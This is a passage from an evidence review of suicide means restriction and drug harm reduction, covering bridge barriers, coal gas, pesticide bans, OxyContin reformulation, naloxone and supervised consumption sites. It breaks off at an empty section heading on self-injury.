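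A sceptical article on the medical news site MDedge points out that many barrier studies found no effect on a region's total suicides, probably because jumping accounts for only 1% to 2% of suicides in the United States. Even a perfect barrier at one site would barely change a regional total, so finding no change is weak evidence that people are dying elsewhere instead.

Platform screen doors do the same job on railways. They stand between the platform and the track and open only when a train has stopped. Two separate reviews found strong evidence that they prevent deaths at the stations that have them. There was no sign of deaths moving to other stations. Because the evidence comes from a few networks in places such as Hong Kong, Japan and South Korea, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence wanted more research.

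Steeg and colleagues found little evidence on residential buildings and car parks, and none on roads. This gap may soon matter to policy. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Golden Gate Bridge Suicide Net Inspires New Federal Barrier Bill* that US senators Alex Padilla and Thom Tillis have introduced a bill to fund barriers at bridges, buildings, parking garages and railway stations, as well as research into which measures work best.

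### Domestic gas in Britain

In the early 1960s, British homes burned gas made from coal, which contained carbon monoxide. Over the following years suppliers reduced the carbon monoxide and then replaced coal gas with natural gas, which contains none. They did this because the new gas was cheaper, not to prevent suicide. Sarchiapone and colleagues credit the psychiatrist Norman Kreitman with one of the first demonstrations, published in 1976, of how this affected suicide rates.

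Between 1962–63 and 1970–71, suicides by domestic gas in England and Wales fell by about 85%, and total suicides fell by a third. In Birmingham, gas suicides fell from 87 in 1962 to 12 in 1970, and total suicides fell from 144 in 1963 to 64 in 1970.

This safeguard had what the seat belt interlock lacked. Households could still cook and heat their homes, so they lost nothing they wanted, and none could keep the old supply. The change covered whole districts within a few years.

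Lim and colleagues collected rates from other countries that made the same change. The table below uses those rates to show how much the fall in gas deaths alone would have reduced total suicides.

| Place and period | Gas deaths as a share of all suicides at the start | Expected change in all suicides | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | 43% | −36% | −33% |
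| Scotland, 1962 to 1975 | 46% | −44% | −10% |
| Netherlands, 1962 to 1973 | 21% | −21% | +31% |
| Switzerland, 1954 to 1965 | 16% | −8% | −18% |
| Belgium, 1968–72 to 1978–81 | 4% | −4% | +34% |

England and Wales come close to the expected figure, which is why the case became famous, but the match is poor elsewhere. In Belgium, gas accounted for so few suicides that removing it could hardly affect the total, so something else must have driven the increase in suicides. Swiss suicides fell by more than the change of gas can explain. The Netherlands and Scotland are harder for supporters of means restriction to explain, because gas suicides there almost disappeared while suicides by other methods rose. Some people may have switched methods, or suicide may have been rising anyway. Lim and colleagues favour the second explanation and point out that more people were getting access to cars and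 to medicines that were dangerous in overdose.

The British case therefore shows that restricting access to a very common method can lower a country's total suicides if the restriction is nearly complete. Other countries may not get the same result.

### Pesticides and Sri Lanka

Pesticide poisoning accounts for up to a fifth of suicides worldwide, mostly in farming communities in poorer countries. The strongest recent evidence on bans is *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)* (Rubbo, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which Steeg and colleagues rated high. In the better studies, some of which allowed for existing trends, pesticide suicides fell by 28% to 61% after a ban, and suicides of all kinds fell by 7% to 45%. In South Korea, a typical case, Lim and colleagues report that pesticide suicides fell by 49% and all suicides by 13% between 2011 and 2013, after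 the country banned one herbicide.

Sri Lanka has the longest record. In the early 1990s it had one of the highest suicide rates in the world. Regulators banned two of the most toxic pesticides in 1984 and the rest of that class in 1995. They banned another product in 1998 and three more between 2008 and 2011.

*Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* (Knipe, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2014) traces the results through police and hospital records. Suicides by self-poisoning fell from a peak of 42 per 100,000 people in 1994–96 to 11 by 2010–12. Their share of all suicides implies that the total rate fell from about 53 to about 23, and that the rate for all other methods combined rose only from about 11 to 12.

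Hospital records suggest that the bans worked by making pesticide poisoning less deadly, not by reducing how often people poisoned themselves. Between 2004 and 2010, admissions for poisoning rose by 41% among men and 56% among women, while the case fatality of pesticide poisoning roughly halved. Better hospital care may explain part of the drop in fatality. Hospitals also counted some transferred patients twice, which inflates the admissions but probably not the trend.

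Suicide rates among people aged 17 to 25 began to fall in the early 1980s, before the first of these bans. Knipe and colleagues suggest that growing awareness of the problem may already have changed how people sold and stored pesticides. They also note that many young women were moving abroad for work, where police would not record their deaths, although the census still counted the women. Earlier bans, in 1970 and 1976, had little effect. People may not have been using those products for suicide, or farmers may have quickly replaced them with others just as toxic.

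Several findings still suggest that the bans caused the decline. Knipe and colleagues found that a statistical model in which risk depends on the calendar year fitted better than one in which it depends on the generation a person was born into, especially for women, as one would expect if something in everyone's surroundings had changed. The civil war is a poor explanation because suicides began falling steeply 14 years before it ended. Sri Lanka decriminalised suicide in 1998, which probably led officials to record more deaths as suicides, so the real decline may be larger than the recorded one.

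*Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* cites a later estimate by Knipe and colleagues that the overall suicide rate had fallen by 70% since 1995 and that 93,000 lives had been saved, mainly through pesticide regulation. The estimate of lives saved depends on how one assumes the rate would have changed without the bans. Even if the true number were half as large, few suicide prevention measures could match it.

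Farmers lose something when a government bans a pesticide, unlike the British households that changed to natural gas. *Suicide by pesticide poisoning in India* (Bonvoisin, Utyasheva and colleagues, 2020) reports that bans in several South Asian countries lowered total suicides without affecting farm output. If so, farmers had little reason to resist the bans.

Restricting pesticides is the only measure with much evidence from poorer countries. About 77% of suicides happen in low- and middle-income countries, but studies of bridges, railways and medicines come almost entirely from rich ones. Lim and colleagues found no research on poisons from Africa or South America. It is unclear whether a measure that worked in Switzerland would work in a city where people live, travel and buy medicine differently.

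### Medicines and firearms

In 1998 the United Kingdom limited how much paracetamol shops and pharmacies could sell in one pack. The aim was to reduce the amount of it kept at home, because people in a crisis often use what is already in the house. Hospital admissions fell by 11% to 31% in five of the six studies that measured them.

The results for deaths are mixed. Most early studies followed the change for only a year or two. A longer study that allowed for earlier trends found 43% fewer paracetamol suicides in England and Wales by 2009. But Sarchiapone and colleagues note that deaths from aspirin and antidepressants fell similarly. The limits also covered aspirin but not antidepressants, so the decline in antidepressant deaths suggests that part of the fall in paracetamol deaths would have happened anyway.

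Evidence on firearm laws is plentiful but weaker. Steeg and colleagues found six reviews covering 38 studies, and rated five of them critically low. A newer review of 27 studies, 25 of them American, concluded that such laws are associated with fewer suicides, but the effects were small and the methods had serious limitations. In a review of suicide among young people, five of six studies found fewer firearm suicides after a restriction and one found more, while total suicides did not fall. That may be because few suicides among young people in the countries studied involved firearms.

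Some individual results are more encouraging. Sarchiapone and colleagues report that firearm suicides in Washington, DC, fell abruptly by 23% after the city banned civilians from buying or possessing handguns in 1976, with no rise in suicides by other methods. American states that require a background check or a waiting period for handgun purchases also have lower rates of firearm suicide. A waiting period is meant to let a crisis pass before the buyer takes the gun home. But states with such laws differ from other states in many ways, and the certainty of this evidence is very low.

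Access to guns may still matter substantially despite the small effects. Researchers often lack good data on who owns guns. Many laws also apply only to new purchases, so they do not make a household that already has several guns any safer.

### Bans, licences and half measures

Partial restrictions usually do less than complete ones. Some countries have restricted sales of a dangerous pesticide to people with an occupational licence. In Great Britain, deaths from one weedkiller rose from between five and ten in 1971 to 30 in 1977, although licensing began in 1972. Deaths also rose in Ireland. In Finland, however, suicides with the pesticide licensed in 1960 fell by almost two thirds within a few years, though the total suicide rate did not fall. Lim and colleagues conclude that bans work better than licences. The comparison is imperfect because governments mostly introduced licences between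 1960 and 1975 and bans after 1984, and the British and Irish numbers are small.

Milder measures to reduce access to pesticides have no better record. One review found five studies of such measures. Only one was large enough to detect an effect, and it found no evidence that fewer people poisoned themselves.

Medicines in England and Wales show a similar difference. In a simple before-and-after comparison, Lim and colleagues found that paracetamol suicides fell by 40% after the limit on pack sizes. When regulators completely withdrew one prescription painkiller between 2005 and 2007, suicides involving it fell by 96%. Doctors had already begun moving patients to other drugs, so the withdrawal itself may account for slightly less than the full drop.

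The pattern holds for physical barriers too. Full-height platform doors prevent more deaths than half-height ones, and a survey of Swiss bridges and buildings found that full barriers worked better than partial ones. The 26% fall during construction at the Golden Gate Bridge and the 73% fall afterward also fit this pattern, although the COVID-19 pandemic occurred during construction and may have affected the first figure.

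How widely a restriction applies matters as much as how strong it is. Suppliers could change the gas in every home in a district, but catalytic converters, which remove most of the carbon monoxide from car exhaust, came only with new cars. After converters were introduced, suicides by car exhaust fell in England, Wales, Scotland, Switzerland and Denmark. Ten years later, they were higher in Australia and had hardly changed in the United States.

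A partial restriction can also miss many of the people at risk. Requiring a licence to buy pesticides stops people who don't farm from buying them, but many of those at risk live on farms. A farmer in a crisis may already hold a licence, and the farmer's family may have access to the pesticides bought with it.

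## Switching to another method when one is blocked

The usual objection to means restriction is substitution, the idea that a determined person will find another way, so a barrier or a ban only changes where or how people die. This would be true if almost everyone who was blocked tried another method and that method was about as deadly.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a restriction blocks B attempts. The blocked method has case fatality f, so without the restriction B × f people would have died. With it, a share s of them switch to a substitute with case fatality g, and B × s × g people die. The difference is:

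deaths averted = B(f − s·g)

The two cases below are invented, and each starts with 100 blocked attempts.

| | f | s | g | Deaths without the restriction | Deaths with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case A | 50% | 40% | 10% | 50 | 4 |
| Invented case B | 5% | 30% | 60% | 5 | 18 |

In case A the restriction averts 46 deaths. Even if all 100 people switched, it would avert 40. In case B the restriction adds 13 deaths, although most people do not switch.

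In this model, a restriction cannot increase deaths if the substitute is no deadlier than the blocked method. If the substitute is deadlier, the restriction increases deaths once s is greater than f/g, which in case B happens when just over 8% of people switch. Regulators therefore have good reason to restrict the deadliest methods first and to be careful about restricting a method that people usually survive.

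The formula leaves out several things. It uses one value of g for everyone who switches, but the people who go to that trouble may be the most determined and so the most likely to die. It ignores injuries among survivors. It also stops at the first switch, although someone who lives through today's crisis may make another attempt years later. If r is the share of the people saved who later die by suicide, the formula becomes:

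lasting deaths averted = B(f − s·g)(1 − r)

With r at 7%, the 46 deaths averted in case A fall to about 43.

Economists have made very different guesses about s. *Methodologies Employed in Economic Evaluation of Suicide Prevention Interventions* (Ryen and Vimefall, 2025) found four evaluations of means restriction, three of which estimated its effect on deaths. One assumed that everyone would switch, one that a few people would, and one that nobody would. The first was a study of a barrier at the Golden Gate Bridge. It also assumed that 12% to 13% of survivors would later die by suicide, but still estimated a cost of only about $180,000 per life saved over 20 years.

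### How long a crisis lasts

An hour's delay helps only if the crisis has eased by the end of it. *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues, 2009) reports interviews with 82 patients at a psychiatric hospital in Innsbruck, Austria, held within three days of a suicide attempt. Nearly half (47.6%) said that ten minutes or less had passed between the first thought of suicide in that episode and the attempt, and 74.4% said they had acted within ten minutes of deciding. A smaller group had been thinking about suicide for at least a day.

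Other samples also point to short crises. *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, an Indian study by Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, reports a median duration of 30 minutes, with half the cases between 5 minutes and two hours. *When?*, from Harvard's Means Matter, describes a study of people who survived nearly fatal attempts. In that study, 24% said they had decided less than five minutes before the attempt, and another 47% said an hour or less. This last sample is especially useful because these people probably resemble those who die by suicide more closely than most survivors do.

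All these figures depend on patients' memory, and some patients may have played down how much they had planned. The figures also exclude people who died. In the Austrian study, patients whose crisis had lasted more than ten minutes scored higher on a standard measure of suicidal intent. If people with stronger intent are more likely to die, interviews with survivors will make the typical fatal crisis look shorter than it is.

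People disagree about whether the short times show that suicide is impulsive. *Reconsidering the Link Between Impulsivity and Suicidal Behavior* (Anestis, Soberay and colleagues, 2014) argues that it rarely if ever is, because an attempt is too frightening and distressing to make without forethought. Its meta-analysis found only a small association between an impulsive personality and suicidal behaviour. Psychiatric Times' *Impulsivity and Suicide Risk* reports that the association was barely above zero in studies that used impulsivity to predict later behaviour. In Deisenhammer and colleagues' own data, the patients who acted within ten minutes were likewise no more impulsive in general than the others.

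Anestis and colleagues also think that researchers have measured planning badly. *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors* supports this view. Among 176 people who had thought about suicide but never acted on it, and who said they had never made a plan, about 65% had thought of a method and 29% of those asked had made some preparation. Planning can also begin long before an attempt. *The forever decision* (2024), a study of 27 Dutch adults who had attempted suicide in the previous year, found that they had chosen a method a median of six years before the attempt.

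*Rapid intensification of suicide risk preceding suicidal behavior* (2023) argues that suicide risk can rise abruptly. It cites earlier research in which perhaps half of people who attempted suicide denied having thought about it, planned it, or both. The findings on planning questions give reason to doubt some of those denials, though probably not all.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Deisenhammer and colleagues timed the current episode, while the Dutch study measured from the first time a person settled on a method. Someone can have a method in mind for six years and still go from decision to attempt in ten minutes. Means restriction depends only on the time from decision to attempt being short, not on suicide being impulsive, and its supporters would do better not to claim that suicide is impulsive.

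A long-standing choice of method may even make people less likely to switch. In *Stability in the choice of method*, Deisenhammer, Kuen and colleagues interviewed 130 patients after a suicide attempt. During the crisis, 63.1% had considered only one method, while 26.9% used a different method from the one they first had in mind. Those whose crisis lasted an hour or less were more likely to stay with one method. But these figures do not measure s, because the patients were not responding to a restriction. Some who considered only one method might have thought of another if the first had been blocked.

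### What happens to people who survive

Seiden's 1978 paper *Where are They now?* tested a claim that opponents of a barrier at the Golden Gate Bridge made for decades, that people would just go elsewhere. It traced deaths among 515 people who had attempted suicide at the bridge and 184 who had made attempts elsewhere. About 90% of the study group did not go on to die by suicide or other violence, though the group's suicide rate was still high compared with that of the general population.

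This is good evidence against the idea that people who are stopped will inevitably die by suicide, but it is weaker evidence about barriers. Someone had usually intervened to stop these people, and many probably received care afterwards, which a barrier does not provide. They may also have been more ambivalent than the people who weren't stopped.

Studies of self-harm patients are much larger. *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm* (Owens, Horrocks and House, 2002) reviewed 90 studies. In the median study, 2% of patients had died by suicide after one year, and around 7% after more than nine years. *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition* (Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell, 2014) updated the review with 177 papers and estimated the risk of suicide at 1.6% after one year, 3.9% after five and 4.2% after ten. In both reviews, more than nine in ten patients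 had not died by suicide about a decade later.

These patients differ somewhat from the people a restriction is meant to save. *Suicide Attempt as a Risk Factor for Completed Suicide* (2016) followed 1,490 residents of a Minnesota county from the first suicide attempt in their medical or coroner's records. Of the 81 who died by suicide, 48 died in that first attempt, so a study that begins with hospital patients would have missed them. Of the 1,442 who survived it, 33 (2.3%) later died by suicide.

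Restricting access to lethal means is supposed to keep people like those 48 alive, and had they lived, their later risk might have been higher than that of the people who survived. Many of the hospital studies also included patients who had injured themselves without wanting to die, which probably lowers the average risk.

The follow-up may be too short as well. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt*, which tracked patients for 37 years, found that the risk remained raised throughout adult life. It cites a common estimate that 10% to 15% of people who attempt suicide eventually die by it. If r is 15%, the 46 deaths averted in case A fall to 39, so the restriction would still save most of those people.

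In the Minnesota study, 27 of the 33 later deaths came within a year of the first attempt. The odds of later suicide were about a fifth as high for survivors who had a psychiatric follow-up appointment as for those who did not. Some of that difference may reflect who gets an appointment or is willing to accept one. Still, these findings suggest that a restriction will save more lives if care reaches people soon after the crisis.

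### Deaths at other sites and by other methods

Researchers cannot observe s directly in a whole population, but they can compare the fall in deaths where the restriction applies with any rise in deaths at other places or by other methods.

The most worrying figure for barriers comes from a 2013 meta-analysis by Pirkis and colleagues. Steeg and colleagues report that it found suicides fell by 86% at the protected sites but rose by 44% at nearby sites. These percentages have different baselines, so the rise would cancel out the fall only if the nearby sites had started with about twice as many deaths (0.86 ÷ 0.44 = 1.95). Pirkis and colleagues estimated that suicides by jumping fell by 28% across the cities they studied.

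England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) pooled seven studies, with 45 years of follow-up in total, and found a rate ratio of 1.46 for deaths at other sites (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 2.54). NICE described this as no significant increase, but the interval is consistent with anything from a 16% fall to deaths more than doubling, so the result is not evidence that displacement does not happen. The central estimate, a 46% rise, is almost the same as the one from Pirkis and colleagues, but the two reviews probably share some studies, so this agreement is not independent confirmation.

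Most likely, some people do go to another site, but fewer than the barrier stops. If so, a city that protects one bridge should also watch the others nearby. Even then, counts at nearby sites don't include people who travel further or use a different method.

The evidence on domestic gas is harder to interpret. Steeg and colleagues report that after suppliers made gas less toxic, suicides by other methods rose by 24% to 66% in eight of 13 countries, fell in two and did not change in three. The increases could reflect widespread switching.

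But switching can hardly explain a large rise in suicides by other methods where gas suicides were rare, as in Belgium. If gas accounted for 10 of every 100 suicides and then became harmless, a 24% rise in the other 90 would add about 22 deaths, more than twice the 10 that the change in gas could have prevented. If gas had instead accounted for 40 of the 100, the same percentage rise in the other 60 would add about 14 deaths, and switching could explain all of them.

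National totals can also hide switching in particular groups. *Trends in solids/liquids poisoning suicide rates in Taiwan* (Lin and Lu, 2011) lists six earlier studies that found switching, mostly among men or young people. One of them, a reanalysis of data from England and Wales, found that deaths by another method had risen among women and younger men, cancelling part of the benefit of safer gas.

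Sri Lanka's pesticide bans show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The national suicide rate for all other methods combined barely rose, but Knipe and colleagues found that the rate for one of those methods roughly doubled among people aged 17 to 25 between 1989–91 and 2010–12. It rose from 6 to 11 per 100,000 among men and from 2 to 4 among women.

### OxyContin and heroin

The clearest case of a restriction that may have increased deaths is the reformulation of OxyContin, a strong prescription opioid painkiller. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced the tablets sold in the United States with a version designed to be harder to misuse. Most people who misused OxyContin did not want to die, but the formula still applies if f and g stand for the risk of death in a year of use.

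The new tablets reduced misuse of OxyContin. *Effect of Abuse-Deterrent Formulation of OxyContin* (Cicero, Ellis and Surratt, 2012) surveyed people entering treatment for opioid dependence. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 35.6% before the change to 12.8% within two years. But in more detailed interviews with 103 of them, 66% said they had switched to another opioid, most often heroin. If two thirds of users switch, the change increases deaths when the substitute is more than 1.5 times as dangerous as the original.

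Deaths involving heroin in the United States rose from about 3,000 in 2010 to about 13,000 in 2015. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states to find out whether the new tablets were responsible. Heroin deaths rose most where OxyContin misuse had been most common, and the gap between states opened only after the reformulation, as would be expected if the new tablets had pushed people towards heroin. The paper estimated that the reformulation could explain as much as 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths after 2010.

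Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) reached a similar conclusion using different methods in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*. They found that heroin deaths began climbing the month after the new tablets arrived, and rose more in places where heroin had already been easier to get. Total deaths from heroin and other opioids did not fall, because a heroin death replaced each prescription opioid death prevented, which means s·g was about equal to f in the formula.

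Not everyone accepts that the tablets played such a large part. *Relationship between Nonmedical Prescription-Opioid Use and Heroin Use* (Compton, Jones and Baldwin, 2016) points out that heroin use was already rising before 2010, when the drug was cheap and increasingly available. It adds that fewer than 4% of people who misused prescription opioids started using heroin within five years.

The second point is weaker than it sounds, because more than ten million Americans misused these painkillers each year, and a few per cent of them would be several hundred thousand people. The first point is more serious. A nationwide rise in heroin supply would not by itself explain why some states did worse than others, but a rise concentrated in the states with the most OxyContin misuse could. The timing and the comparison between states make it likely that the reformulation caused a substantial share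 of the increase, but the 80% figure is best read as an upper estimate.

The longer-term results look worse. In *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, Powell and Pacula (2021) found that the states most exposed to the change later had larger increases in deaths involving cocaine and fentanyl, a much more potent synthetic opioid. They argue that the move to illegal drugs helped those markets grow, which raised total overdose deaths. If they are right, g was not fixed, because the substitute became more dangerous after people had switched to it.

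This later effect is harder to establish, because fentanyl reached different parts of the country at different times for reasons that may be unrelated to OxyContin. The new tablets may also have kept some patients from starting to misuse opioids. A study of deaths in the first few years would largely miss that benefit.

### What decides the outcome

Dependence is probably the main reason the OxyContin change turned out so differently from the pesticide bans. Someone in a suicidal crisis may feel less desperate after a few hours, but the same delay puts a person dependent on opioids into withdrawal, which makes the need stronger, and the need returns every day. Restriction alone is therefore a poor way to protect people who are already dependent. They also need treatment or a safer way to meet the need, such as supervised drug use.

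A longer crisis also leaves more time to switch methods. The Austrian patients who had been thinking about suicide for a day or more had stronger intent and could have found an alternative. A barrier or a waiting period probably protects them less than it protects someone who decided ten minutes ago.

How dangerous a substitute method is depends on which methods people know about as well as which they can obtain. Taiwan restricted access to pesticides in the 1980s, when other means of suicide were easy to obtain and, according to Lin and Lu, carried no particular stigma. Between 1983 and 1993, suicides by poisoning fell from 12.6 to 3.7 per 100,000 men and from 10.0 to 2.6 per 100,000 women, and suicides by other methods did not generally rise. The number of farmers was also shrinking, which explains part of the fall. Lin and Lu suggest that people did not switch because the alternatives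 were not yet widely used in Taiwan. From 1991 to 2005, newer methods spread and suicide rates by nearly every method rose.

If familiarity matters this much, information about other methods can undo the protection a physical restriction provides. Someone in crisis who learns of an alternative from a news report or a chatbot could be more likely to switch methods and more likely to die.

The effort of switching varies more than any of the other conditions. A person at a protected bridge may have to travel across a city to find another site, and in that time the crisis may pass or someone may notice. A person refused by a chatbot can open a different one in seconds. If the second chatbot is no more dangerous than the first would have been without its safeguard, the refusal has done little harm or good. If the second is more dangerous, the refusal may have made things worse, as in case B. A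 company that scores only its own chatbot's replies would not see either result, because the user has left.

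## Harm reduction: lowering the damage while the behaviour continues

When Purdue Pharma made OxyContin harder to misuse, people dependent on opioids still needed them, and many turned to heroin. Because such a need can persist, a nurse or outreach worker practising harm reduction accepts that the person may carry on, keeps in touch without requiring abstinence, and tries to make each episode less dangerous.

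Means restriction makes the act itself harder. Harm reduction leaves the act possible and may even make it easier, so critics fear that more people will do it, or do it for longer. Suppose that refusing to help prevents a share a of episodes, and that each remaining episode carries a risk of death p. Suppose also that help lowers this risk to q but increases the number of episodes by a share e. Harm reduction then leads to fewer deaths if:

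(1 + e) × q < (1 − a) × p

As a hypothetical example, if refusal prevents 10% of episodes and help halves the risk of death in each, help leads to fewer deaths than refusal unless it increases the behaviour by more than 80%. If refusal prevents 60% of episodes, the same help leads to more deaths than refusal, even if it doesn't increase the behaviour. The inequality leaves out the chance that someone who keeps coming back will eventually accept treatment, a benefit that harm reduction workers count on.

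### Syringes, prescribed opioids and naloxone

Syringe programmes give people sterile equipment so that they don't catch HIV or hepatitis C from sharing. The evidence is observational, partly because few researchers would deny clean equipment to a comparison group. A Cochrane review by Platt and colleagues (2017), *Needle syringe programmes and opioid substitution therapy*, found 76% fewer new hepatitis C infections in Europe among people with good access to syringes. Worldwide, the reduction was only 21%, with a confidence interval that included no effect. People who had both clean syringes and treatment with a prescribed opioid had 74% fewer infections.

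A clean syringe does not make the drug inside it safer. *Exploring disparities* (2025), a study of equipment distribution and opioid deaths across Ontario, concludes that equipment alone cannot solve the problem of a toxic drug supply.

In opioid agonist treatment, a doctor prescribes an opioid such as methadone or buprenorphine to prevent withdrawal, so the patient has less need to buy from a dealer. This treatment has the strongest evidence in the field because researchers have tested it in randomised trials. *Methadone maintenance therapy versus no opioid replacement therapy* (Mattick and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 11 trials with 1,969 participants and found that patients on methadone were about a third less likely to still be using heroin than those given no replacement opioid. Too few people died in the trials to show whether methadone saved lives.

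In a small Swedish trial of buprenorphine (Kakko and colleagues, 2003), four of the 20 patients given placebo died within a year, and none of the 20 given buprenorphine did. Most of the evidence on deaths comes from much larger cohort studies. *Mortality risk during and after opioid substitution treatment* (Sordo and colleagues, 2017) pooled 19 cohorts and found 11.3 deaths per 1,000 person-years while people were taking methadone and 36.1 after they stopped. People who leave treatment may already have been doing worse, so methadone probably doesn't account for the whole threefold difference.

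Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose if someone gives it in time. Walley and colleagues (2013) studied 19 Massachusetts communities as they began training people to recognise overdoses and handing out naloxone. Compared with no programme, overdose death rates were 27% lower in communities with a modest programme and 46% lower in those that trained the most people. The study was an interrupted time series, so another change at the same time could explain part of the effect.

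The HEALing Communities Study (2024), a large randomised trial, assigned 67 American communities either to start a broad campaign that included naloxone and opioid agonist treatment, or to wait. Opioid overdose deaths were 9% lower in the communities that started the campaign, but the confidence interval ran from 24% lower to 9% higher. Those communities had put fewer than half of their planned measures in place when the comparison year began, so the trial is better evidence of how slowly such campaigns start than of naloxone's effect.

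Some economists think naloxone encourages riskier drug use, much as Peltzman thought safer cars encouraged worse driving. Doleac and Mukherjee compared American states before and after they made naloxone easier to get, and found more opioid-related emergency visits and no fall in deaths. But a law that widens access is a poor measure of how many people carry naloxone, and some of the extra visits may have been by people who would otherwise have died.

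### Supervised consumption sites

At a supervised consumption site, people take drugs bought elsewhere while trained staff watch for signs of overdose. The best-known study is of Insite in Vancouver, which opened in September 2003 as the first officially approved site in North America. *Reduction in overdose mortality* (Marshall, Milloy and colleagues, 2011) used coroners' records to compare overdose deaths before and after the opening, both within 500 metres of the site and in the rest of the city.

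| Area | Deaths per 100,000 person-years, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 500 metres | 253.8 | 165.1 | −35% |
| Rest of Vancouver | 7.6 | 6.9 | −9% |

If the death rate around Insite had fallen only as much as in the rest of the city, it would have dropped to about 230, so the site may have lowered deaths nearby by about 28%. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048).

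The fall in deaths is also surprisingly large for the size of the service. Insite had 12 seats and about 500 injections a day, in a neighbourhood where about 5,000 people injected drugs, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Supervised Consumption Sites and Overdose Mortality*. That was around 5% of all injections there. If those injections were about as dangerous as the others, rescuing everyone who overdosed on site would have cut deaths by about 5%. The rest of the fall would have to come from the site attracting people at unusually high risk, from visitors behaving more safely elsewhere or entering treatment, or from chance and other changes in the area.

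Studies from later years, when fentanyl had made the drug supply far more dangerous, have produced conflicting results. Garipy, Prowse and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality*, reviewed six of them, all Canadian and none a randomised trial.

| Place and period | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2015–2017 | Similar areas without a site | No significant difference |
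| Ontario, 2014–2021 | Weighted mix of areas without a site | No association overall; fewer deaths in London and Thunder Bay |
| Ontario, 2014–2021 | None | Death rate flat in areas with a site, rising in areas without |
| Four Alberta cities, 2013–2019 | None | About six fewer deaths a month in Edmonton; no clear change in the other three |
| Toronto, 2017 and 2019 | None | 67% fewer deaths within 500 metres of a site; no significant change further away |
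| Alberta, 2017–2020 | None | Fewer fentanyl deaths when sites had more visits |

The two studies with comparison groups are the most reliable, and neither found a province-wide effect. But the British Columbia study left out Insite's neighbourhood, where overdose deaths were highest, because the researcher could find no similar area to compare it with.

Toronto's 67% is a before-and-after figure. In a correction to the review, Garipy, Prowse and colleagues (2026) added that the Toronto researchers also found fewer deaths closer to the sites after adjusting for neighbourhoods' social conditions and health services. The Alberta correlation is much weaker evidence. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, visits to the province's sites fell by 64% while fentanyl deaths rose by 118%, but the pandemic could have caused both changes.

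Coverage probably explains much of the disagreement. Supervised sites in Ontario cover less than 1% of the occasions when people there risk an overdose, so even a perfect service would barely change the provincial total. Most people who die of an overdose are alone at home. Many sites also lack a room for smoking, now the most common way of taking these drugs in Canada.

The results on site are much clearer. Between 2017 and 2024, staff at Canada's federally approved sites responded to more than 60,000 overdoses and reported no deaths. Nobody knows how many of those overdoses would have been fatal elsewhere. If one in a hundred would have been, the sites saved about 600 lives, during a period when opioids killed more than 47,000 Canadians. A benefit of that size would be worthwhile but almost impossible to detect in provincial statistics.

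A small space inside a shelter can reach a larger share of the people at risk. *Innovations at the intersection of homelessness and substance use* (2025) describes a room in a Hamilton shelter where residents could take prescribed opioids under supervision. Non-fatal overdoses fell from 0.93 to 0.17 per 100 nights of bed use. Residents received safer drugs as well as supervision, so the effect of supervision alone can't be determined from this drop.

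### What happened when sites closed

Closing a site is a rough test of its effects. Alberta announced in September 2024 that it would close the site in Red Deer, and did so on March 31, 2025. Day, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) followed 381 of its clients and compared them with 300 clients of a site in Lethbridge that stayed open. According to Global News, the Canadian Centre of Recovery Excellence, which carried out the study, said the closure had not increased deaths, emergency department visits or ambulance calls among clients, and that many of them were now taking treatment medication.

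The study is too small to support the first claim. ODPRN's *Critical Appraisal of “Healthcare utilization and mortality after overdose prevention site closure”* (2026), from a network of Ontario drug policy researchers, reports that only 11 people died in the 26 weeks before and after the closure. The study could reliably detect a rise in ambulance calls only if they nearly doubled. CATIE, a Canadian source of information on HIV and hepatitis C, notes that Day and colleagues warned about this lack of statistical power.

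The claim about treatment is also doubtful. More clients began opioid agonist treatment after the announcement, but a mobile addiction clinic had opened in the site's car park in December 2024, and the numbers declined again after the closure. Hospital admissions rose slightly. Meanwhile, Red Deer's drug supply was becoming more dangerous than Lethbridge's, which would make the closure look more harmful than it was.

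ODPRN also criticises undisclosed interests. The centre is an agency of the Alberta government, and Day had been paid to give expert evidence for Ontario in a court case over the province's closures. The critics aren't neutral either, since one of them, Ahmed Bayoumi, helped write the Toronto study, but their point about sample size is still valid.

Ontario went much further than Alberta. The Pointer's *The closure of Niagara’s safe consumption and treatment site causes immediate impacts* (2026) reports that the province ordered nine sites to close in March 2025. A year later it withdrew funding from others, and by mid-June 2026 only three of the remaining eight were open. Future of Good's *Ontario is closing its supervised consumption sites, calling them a failure* reports that the government cited the Red Deer study as support and planned to move clients to treatment centres called HART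 hubs.

Overdose calls have since gone up. The Canadian Drug Policy Coalition's *Organizations Worldwide Denounce Ontario’s Decision to Defund Remaining Supervised Consumption Sites* (2026) reports that in Toronto, monthly ambulance calls for opioids rose from 192 in March 2025 to 350 in January 2026, and in Hamilton, they rose from 66 in April 2025 to 199 in February 2026. These are raw counts from a campaign group, and comparing single months can exaggerate a trend. But CBC's *Overdose calls to paramedics on the rise in several Ontario cities* (2026) found that non-fatal overdose calls in Hamilton nearly tripled in the first five months of 2026, and rose in three other cities.

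Some increase in ambulance calls was likely even if the closures did no harm, because staff at a site treat many overdoses without calling an ambulance. The researchers and social workers CBC consulted also suggested that the drug supply had become more toxic. The Ontario figures are therefore a reason for concern, but they do not show how many people the closures have harmed. Comparing both deaths and calls with those in similar cities that kept their sites would be far more informative.

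### Self-injury

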